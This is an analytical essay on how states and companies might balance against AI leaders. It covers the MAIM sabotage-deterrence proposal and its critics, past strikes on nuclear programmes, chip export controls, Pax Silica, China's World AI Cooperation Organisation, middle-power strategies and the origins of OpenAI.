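Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

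Under MAIM, governments deter a rival by threatening its AI project. A government that saw a rival heading for sole control of superintelligence would begin with spying and covert interference. If the rival carried on, the government could move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each step would show that it was prepared to take the next. The government would act before the project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

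Hendrycks and his co-authors think the world is already close to this situation, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a few states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Preparing attacks on a rival's technology is already part of intelligence agencies' job, so they don't need to believe in superintelligence to do it.

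*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes policies meant to make this situation less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which actions they would not tolerate and how they would respond, avoid hardening their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for decisive advantage, and eventually let others inspect them.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), complain that the MAIM proposal doesn't clearly separate prediction from recommendation. The distinction matters because there is much better evidence that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage than that governments are willing to sabotage them. There is no public evidence that a government has disabled another country's frontier AI project, although the United States openly seeks dominance and has held the lead throughout. Supporters could answer that nobody has yet made the kind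 of bid that would trigger MAIM.

### Could the threat stop a determined leader?

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human involvement. But a company could approach that point gradually, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest, and no share of automated research below 100% is an obvious reason to attack.

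Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to find out how much would trigger one. The comparison is weak, though, because rivals have little to gain from a blackout in peacetime, while AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate a little more of their research every month.

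A clear red line would also be useless if the rival noticed too late that the leader had crossed it. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time, but problems with detection could use up much of it. A government that expected to notice late would have to act early, on weak evidence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who criticised MAIM for the research organisation RAND, worry about such premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame it on the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM.

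China might also see the progress clearly and still not feel threatened. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, predicts that Chinese intelligence will follow American projects closely. But it also says that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence.

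Developers could make sabotage harder by moving data centres underground or spreading training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think the time and money this would take would put a developer at a disadvantage. They are probably right about the largest training runs, for now. A finished model is much harder to destroy, because its owner can keep copies in several places. Ukraine moved government data to foreign cloud services in 2022, so a Russian missile strike on a government data centre early in the war did much less damage than it might have. An attacker would therefore do best to act before training finished, when it would know least about the model's abilities.

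The leader's ability to recover from an attack is a more serious problem for deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well ignore it. In the earlier example of a hidden project, a 58% chance of being stopped was enough to deter the leader, partly because it would also lose 20 units in an attack. If sabotage destroys only the project, the chance has to be 87.5% to deter the leader, and higher still if the leader can rebuild and try again.

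Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't deter. The leader would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and if it pressed on despite repeated warnings, it would reveal its intentions. This seems right, but it is a smaller claim than saying MAIM deters, because slowing the leader down gives its rivals more time but doesn't make the leader stop.

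### What could happen after an attack

An attack could lead to a much larger war, so the leader may be able to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The United States could also harden its sites, hide its progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney consider this strategy risky but not obviously worse than a badly coordinated version of MAIM.

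Retaliation requires knowing whom to punish. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker might keep a cyberattack, sabotage or even an assassination secret, whereas a large air strike would be obvious. Secrecy makes sabotage safer for the attacker. It also means the leader might punish the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

Sabotage would be especially dangerous if it affected a country's nuclear warning or command systems. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate nuclear launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A state that did so would have less time to find out whether a failure was deliberate.

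Fearon's work gives some idea of how large a first-strike advantage would have to be to rule out a stable peace. If a state had a 70% chance of winning when it struck first and a 30% chance when it was struck first, no peaceful division would be stable when the two sides' combined costs of war were less than 40% of the value of what they were fighting over. Nuclear weapons normally make the costs much higher than that. An AI that could disarm an opponent would lower the attacker's costs, and an attacker that merely believed its AI could do this would also expect lower costs.

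A leader can try to prevent an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, by threatening to punish it, or by giving rivals a reason to prefer peace. Mueller covers all three, but the approaches can conflict. A secret, well-defended programme is harder to sabotage, but it looks more like preparation for a takeover. Opening it to inspection would reassure rivals while showing them what to attack, which is roughly why Stalin distrusted the Baruch Plan.

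Other RAND work puts more weight on surviving a rival's success. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that threats of sabotage would be credible and calls for restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader. But nobody can design defences against weapons that nobody has imagined, so this approach is more convincing for AGI than for a superintelligence that outclasses everyone.

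### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash are far more sceptical than Hendrycks and his co-authors that a preventive attack is likely. They argue that a government would be under more pressure to go to war over AGI if its leaders expected AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and under still more if they also expected rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first.

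This is a demanding set of beliefs. A government that gave each belief a 60% chance of being true, and treated the four as independent, would put the chance that all were true at 13%. The figure should be higher, because the beliefs aren't independent. Very rapid change, for example, would make decisive military advantages more likely. But if even one belief is wrong, the case for war gets much weaker. A rival that can copy the leader within a year has a good reason to wait.

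RAND's research summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they don't know. The second effect seems likely to be stronger when leaders are considering an open attack on a nuclear power, since the risk of retaliation is immediate and fairly well understood. But a government considering covert sabotage might reason that it had little to lose.

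The beliefs could also change quickly. A public demonstration of an AI that could find submarines, or a laboratory's announcement that it had fully automated its research, might convince a government that had been sceptical a week earlier. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. Persuading leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying little will leave those leaders unprepared.

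Some Americans already discuss attacking a Chinese project. In an August report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) on how AGI might change the balance between the two countries, Jacob Stokes wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, the United States should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres before China had AGI. A leading state may be quicker to consider an attack than its rival, since it has more to lose by being overtaken.

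### What happened to nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, which gives the debate some evidence from outside AI. The table lists the best-known cases.

| Date | Attackers | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–44 | Britain, the United States and the Norwegian resistance | A heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Germany stopped production there, though its bomb project was far from success |
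| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Iraq pursued a larger secret programme |
| 2007 | Israel | A reactor in eastern Syria | Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it |
| By 2010 | Reportedly the United States and Israel | Iranian centrifuges, with the Stuxnet computer worm | Iran replaced the damaged machines and kept expanding |
| June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States | Iran's enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | A 12-day war, and a delay that officials put at anything from months to two years |

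*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons from 1941 to 2000. It found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to accept serious consequences.

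If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be more likely to attack a Chinese programme than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, but only China is an autocracy. The pattern may not hold, because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and both the United States and China can.

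Nuclear weapons don't make a country immune to attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged long-range bombers in Russia's nuclear forces. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But both attacks took place in wars that had already begun, so they are weaker evidence about whether China would start one.

The attacks had mixed results. The Syrian reactor was a single large target, and its destruction ended the project as far as anyone knows. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor turned a hesitant programme into a determined and better-hidden one. Others put more weight on Saddam Hussein's existing ambitions, which might have produced a bomb sooner if the reactor had survived.

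Iran's nuclear programme was spread over several sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. The American and Israeli strikes in 2025 badly damaged these sites, which gained the attackers time. But international inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less about what remained of the programme.

An AI programme looks more like Iran's nuclear programme than Syria's. It has many sites, its most valuable product, the model weights, fits on a set of disks, and its engineers would still know how to build the next model after an attack. An attack might also persuade a company or government that had shared its research to hide it. But a year's delay would matter much more in AI than it did in Iran, because America's lead could be less than a year.

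### Attacks on data centres

Data centres have become military targets, though so far not because of a rival's AI programme. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a middle-sized country is willing and able to hit an American company's computers abroad, but not that anyone will go to war to stop superintelligence, because Amazon's customers use the data centres for ordinary business and the conflict was already under way.

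The bombed sites were also close to Iran and outside the United States. If American companies move more of their computing to the Gulf, rivals will be able to attack it with less risk of provoking the response that an attack on Texas or Virginia would. But destroying the Gulf sites would leave most of America's AI capacity intact, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

### Does sabotage need a coalition?

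Sabotage needs only one willing state, whereas the states that fought Napoleon formed alliances. Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor alone. In 2007 it asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor, and when he declined, Israel bombed it itself.

The more states that can sabotage a project, the more likely it is that at least one will. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tried would be about 40%. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if they gave up hope of disrupting or copying the leader. They add that a fully automated project could alarm the leader's own allies, who would also suffer if its developer lost control of it.

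Rivals would still be tempted to leave sabotage or an attack to others, because all of them would benefit from a delay but only the one that acted would risk retaliation. That may be why states have often sought partners. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear programme, but the Soviets showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later.

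Partners can also supply what an attacker lacks. In 2025 Israel could damage many of Iran's sites but lacked the heavy bombs needed for the one inside a mountain, which the United States had. Against an AI leader, a partner might contribute good intelligence or control over part of the chip supply chain. A single state may be able to interrupt a training run, but cutting off the leader's supplies for years would usually take several states.

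One state's sabotage could give a coalition the time it needs. In the earlier example, a leader that doubled its strength every year passed a coalition with 48 usable units in 3.2 months. If sabotage stopped all of the leader's growth for six months, it would pass the coalition after 9.2 months, which is later than if the coalition cooperated perfectly but no one sabotaged the leader. The other states would still have to use the time. Israel set Iraq's nuclear programme back in 1981, but foreign governments did little about it for the rest of the decade, and inspectors learned how far it had advanced only after Iraq lost a war over Kuwait.

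## Are states forming coalitions against the AI leaders now?

No group of states has yet combined to stop the United States from leading in AI. China is trying to catch up mostly on its own, the United States leads the richest AI coalition, and many other governments are taking what they can get from both countries.

Scholars found soft balancing hard to identify after the Iraq War because a government that fears American power may act much like one that only wants a good deal. A stricter test counts a move as balancing only if it aims to limit a leader's power and requires the state making it to give something up. A hospital in Nairobi that runs a Chinese model because it is cheap meets neither condition. In 2023 the Netherlands restricted sales to China of some chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which meets both conditions. The restrictions were meant to keep China from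 making advanced chips, and ASML lost business in one of its largest markets. But the Dutch acted at the urging of the United States, which is ahead of China in AI.

### China's answer to the export controls

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, and the Trump administration has since relaxed some of them. China describes the controls as an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

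China was trying to make its own chips long before the controls, which may have made the policy more urgent but did not cause it. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and a 2015 plan aimed to make 70% of core components and materials at home by 2025. The fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two rounds together.

China has also refused American chips it could have bought. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a processor Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. That left them with domestic chips, whose software was generally harder to use. This is internal balancing by the stricter test, because China is accepting a serious disadvantage to make itself harder to cut off.

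Whether the controls have worked is much less clear. Several pieces of evidence suggest that they slowed China down:

- Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a shortage of money.
- In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for the training.
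- China has only about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. It would probably have a good deal more if its companies could buy freely, since smugglers have found so many customers there.

Other evidence suggests that the controls sped up self-reliance:

- In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a seven-nanometre processor made in China, which was more advanced than many American officials had thought possible under the controls.
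- DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules. Its engineers found ways around the slow connections between chips, and the model was unusually cheap to train.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He had sales to lose, and a company that isn't allowed to sell its best products would lose market share even if its competitors stood still.

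Business Standard reported in October 2026 that China had been closing the gap in chipmaking and advanced AI but still trailed. This fits either view, since nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

Both sides may be right, but about different periods. Even if Huawei's output of AI compute, less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, doubled relative to Nvidia's every year, Huawei would not catch up until 2031. If AI gave someone a decisive advantage before then, the controls would have held China back when it mattered most. If that advantage came later, the controls' main effect might be a large Chinese chip industry that sells to the rest of the world and that Washington can't cut off.

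China has fought back by restricting its own exports. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, whose processing it dominates. That November it suspended the controls for a year, after talks in which the United States suspended a rule extending US export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The Chinese controls would have reduced Chinese exporters' sales, and their purpose was to limit what the United States could do to China. China also won a concession with them, which France, Germany and Russia did not manage over Iraq.

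### Are open models a form of balancing?

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked behind only two Claude models on the Vals Index, which compares AI models. Users in China and abroad have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times.

These releases make it harder for American AI companies to charge high prices, but they hurt Chinese companies too. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Alicia García Herrero says that Chinese companies are earning almost no visible profit from world-class models, because nobody can charge much for something that anyone can download.

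Releasing open models is costly and reduces an American advantage, but most of the Chinese releases look like ordinary commerce rather than an attempt to weaken the United States. A company that enters a market late, with few chips to serve customers and little reputation abroad, has a commercial reason to give its product away. The Chinese state has found open models useful, since they make its diplomacy more attractive, and Xi Jinping has praised them. But Chinese agencies have also reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. A government that valued open models mainly as a weapon against American companies would have little reason to consider restricting downloads.

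### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supplies needed to build AI. Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026) lists the founding signatories as the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026, and Qatar and India are also members.

On 15 November 2026 these ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on what they need to protect. One category is "sensitive technologies", meaning goods, software and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or too much economic leverage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, with five proposed topics:

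- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself.

The term "super intelligence", which the declaration uses throughout, may simply mean AI. The White House requires American officials to use it for AI in general, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), and a footnote says that some participants take it to mean artificial intelligence.

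The signatories accepted very few obligations. The text contains no spending target, no common list of banned exports and no penalty for members that let technology leak. They promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government decides its own policy. Israel's government puts more emphasis on preventing leaks, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. After almost a year, the members had mainly agreed on definitions, although the working groups may produce stricter rules.

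Pax Silica doesn't fit a simple theory of balancing well, because its members have joined the leading country, and the implicit target is China, which is second. Walt's theory explains this better. Japan, South Korea, India and Australia all have more reason to worry about China's military than America's, and Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their disputed border in 2020. For these four countries, membership is an easy way to balance against China. Qatar and the UAE are far from China and have no comparable dispute with it, so they are closer to bandwagoning for profit.

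The UAE shows what a state can gain by joining the leader. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes how Abu Dhabi gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for advanced American models and huge investments in data centres. Chatham House calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state". More recently, the United States relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after the country supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). But closeness to the United States also has risks, since some of the data centres that Iran bombed in March were in the UAE.

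The membership also makes a future coalition against the United States less likely, because the countries that could most easily cut off its supply of AI hardware have moved closer to it. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chipmaking chemicals and machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission expected to sign the declaration within about a week of the ceremony. Taiwan, whose factories produce Nvidia's best chips, was not among the ten signatories, but it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

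### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China's group is larger, poorer and more formal. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The other founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Serbia. Iran, Vietnam and six others joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. By November there were 38 signatories. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reported that China had ratified the agreement and Russia's government had accepted it.

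SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's people. The true figure seems closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. The members other than China have little of the world's AI compute.

The organisation operates outside the United Nations, although its stated aims include supporting the UN's work on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the organisation will promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops safely and fairly. It is meant to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and support open-source software. A council of members will make decisions, and a secretariat will carry them out. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet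 states, adds that it will also harmonise technical standards. None of these accounts mentions a duty to share chips, restrict trade with the United States or help a member that comes under pressure.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher who contributed to the CEIAS collection, thinks the organisation so far mostly brings together things China was already doing with individual countries. She points out that little was known in August about its funding or how it would work. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously, arguing that an institution can be very influential by training officials and setting standards, even if its founding document is vague. The two views are compatible. If 38 countries gradually adopt Chinese technical standards, American companies could find it harder to sell to them. But this would take years and would not limit what the United States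 could do with its best models.

For China, the organisation is a form of soft balancing. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country and openly criticised chip export restrictions, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China funds part of this diplomacy. Chatham House reports plans for about 5,000 training places, and the research lab AidData, quoted by Business Standard, counts 77 low- and middle-income countries where China has provided grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI.

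Most other members seem to be joining more to get help than to limit American power. Lesotho and Togo can't realistically limit it, and membership requires almost nothing of them. Russia and Iran do want to weaken the United States, but they wanted that before useful language models existed.

The agreement also took a year to go from a proposal to a signing ceremony, even though it requires very little of anyone. In the earlier example, a coalition that slow could stop only a leader that grew by less than 20% a year. An agreement to withhold chips or share military secrets would probably take longer to negotiate.

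### What middle powers have said and paid for

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "the middle powers must act together", because countries left out of decisions would be exploited by those making them (quoted in Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers*). He was talking about trade and security as well as AI. He argued that great powers had begun to use economic ties to coerce other countries, and that each country would get worse terms if it negotiated alone.

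*Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, applies this to AI. The European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would do joint research and share their supercomputers. They would also offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. ECFR accepts that none of them can afford to reach the frontier alone. In 2024 the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13. ECFR therefore suggests betting on different approaches, such as AI for robots, that might need less money.

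The largest sum behind the proposal is the EU's €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", supercomputing sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips each. If the EU built five, as it has discussed, and each chip was worth 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, the sites would together have the computing power of 1.25 million H100s. That is about 7% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total, which will have grown a great deal by the time the sites open. France and Germany also announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract money and the backing of 30 leading researchers. Both projects are European. ECFR would like other middle powers to pay for a share of the gigafactories in return for access, but this is still only a suggestion.

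Pooling all the AI compute outside the United States and China would not close the gap with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that this compute is about 18% of the world's total. A coalition that controlled all of it would have a quarter as much as the United States, and American companies already own much of it.

Supporters of cooperation therefore tend to aim for less than equality. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep a meaningful choice between the two leaders if they act together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a similar case about defence against AI-enabled hacking, where earlier cyber crises suggest that countries do better when they cooperate. Sharing warnings about software flaws is much cheaper than building a frontier model and doesn't require a country to give anything up.

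The sceptics doubt that even this much is realistic. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), says that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will increase that dependence. The Hindustan Times article points out that such a diverse group is unlikely to share many interests. India and Japan worry about China, for example, while Brazil has joined China's AI organisation. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, argues that every choice open to these countries leaves them dependent to some degree, since even a home-built system needs foreign chips and cloud services. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends that Britain and Canada stop trying to match the leaders and concentrate on using AI widely in farming, shipbuilding and health care.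 This is sensible economic policy, but it does not amount to balancing against the leaders.

### The test in June 2026

American allies had a good reason to balance against the United States in the summer of 2026. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, but later lifted the restrictions on both companies. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this a stark reminder of how much the world depends on Washington's whims.

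The allies did not form a coalition in response to the cut-off, and five months later Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration. This is only limited evidence that cut-offs don't provoke coalitions, because the restrictions were brief, those four countries had already joined Pax Silica, and governments need more than five months to change course. The cut-off may still have pushed some countries towards China. Blablová thinks such rapid changes in American policy could make China seem the more predictable partner. But among rich allies, learning how dependent they were seems at first to have strengthened their wish to stay on good terms with the supplier.

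Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the right response depends on how fast the best AI improves and how far it stays ahead of cheap alternatives. They combine these two factors into four possible worlds: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". If cheap models stay close behind, a country can use them, and a joint project to build a frontier model would waste money. In Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States would be able to keep its best systems to itself and would have a strong reason to do so. A middle power's best hope might then be to control something the United States needed. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones.

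A country can't acquire a chokepoint quickly. Their own example of a successful bet is Taiwan's investment in semiconductors, which began in the early 1980s and took decades to make the island indispensable. If AI progress is fast, only countries that already have a chokepoint could use one.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a more aggressive plan. Middle powers would use their place in the chip supply chain to keep as much economic and military power as possible while AI advances. If the United States did not offer them enough access for their national security, they would be willing to side with China. They would also use their leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refused to help the United States or China disempower them.

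An ally's threat to withhold a chokepoint technology from the United States would be balancing by any definition, because it would limit the leader and could be extremely expensive. A Dutch government that stopped ASML's sales to chipmakers supplying American companies would be threatening the country that helps defend it against Russia. The United States could also block ASML's most advanced machines, because they rely on American parts, including a light source made by ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. No ally with a chokepoint appears to have made such a threat, although the possibility may make Washington a little more careful.

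Middle powers have mostly spent money on making a future cut-off less damaging, by buying computers and supporting local companies such as France's Mistral. This is partly internal balancing, because they want to limit what the United States can do to them. But they aren't trying to slow the United States down or reduce its lead, and many have agreed to help protect that lead.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, Matan Chorev of RAND expects AI to widen the gap between the great powers and emerging ones, none of which has the necessary combination of chips, talent, money and energy. But he also thinks the United States and China will find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into dominance, because they will still need other countries' resources and markets.

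### Countries that want both

Some governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan has gone furthest to avoid that choice. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign China's agreement. The table draws on Business Standard and, for the UAE, The National.

| Country | Ties with the United States | Ties with China | Best description |
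|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined Pax Silica; an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion | Founding member of China's organisation; a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025 | Hedging |
| Indonesia | Wants to take part in both groups, and has nickel and copper to offer | Founding member of China's organisation | Hedging, with firmer ties to China so far |
| Saudi Arabia | A deal with Nvidia for advanced chips | The Saudi company Humain built a platform on a Chinese open model | Commerce that also works as a hedge |
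| Singapore | Founding member of Pax Silica; Anthropic is opening an office there | Considering joining China's organisation | Aligned with the United States, exploring a hedge |
| UAE | Member of Pax Silica; site of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus | None reported in these accounts | Bandwagoning |

Kazakhstan would probably want Western investors even if the United States had no lead in AI. It has long borders with Russia and China, sends most of its oil exports through Russia, and has tried to balance its ties with larger powers since it became independent in 1991. The US lead matters mainly because it gives Washington something valuable to offer, and Kazakhstan can offer minerals and cheap electricity in return.

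Saudi Arabia's arrangement leaves it more dependent on the United States than on China. China can't take back an open model once Humain has downloaded it, so the Saudis depend on Beijing only for later versions, but they depend on the United States for every new shipment of Nvidia chips. A country that combines Chinese models with American chips is therefore much better protected against high prices for American models than against an American embargo.

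The United States has begun to object to hedging. The State Department told Business Standard that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they are substantively engaged in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". It did not say how much engagement would disqualify a country. Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration a few weeks later. Its absence is consistent with the warning but doesn't prove that Washington kept it out, since the declaration was still open to others.

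Making countries choose between the United States and China could backfire. As long as countries can join China's organisation without penalty, governments with no wish to oppose the United States will join for the training and contacts. If joining means losing access to American chips, most of them may leave, but Washington would then face a smaller, more committed group that prefers China. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by Business Standard, notes that China needs to court these "swing countries" more than the United States does, because the United States already has a strong network of allies. China might therefore be willing to offer more to countries that Washington turned away.

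The warning is hardest to enforce against a country that the United States needs. Indonesia has the world's largest nickel reserves but isn't yet in Pax Silica, so Washington can exclude it without expelling a member. Singapore helped found the group, has one of the world's busiest ports and makes a significant share of the world's chips. If it also joins the Chinese organisation, the State Department will have to decide whether to enforce the warning.

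## Do AI companies that pull ahead provoke similar coalitions?

AI companies that pull ahead have provoked new competitors, cheaper models and disputes with governments, but so far not much of a coalition. Their rivals share some of the worries of the states that faced Napoleon, but they also have options those states lacked, such as merging, hiring away the leader's engineers or buying its shares.

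### How fear of Google produced OpenAI

The clearest case of balancing among AI companies is OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public this email and much of the founders' other correspondence. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

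The founders soon had problems that are common in alliances. They announced $1 billion in commitments, but OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. They also came to fear one another. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to him that they all worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk left the board a few months later.

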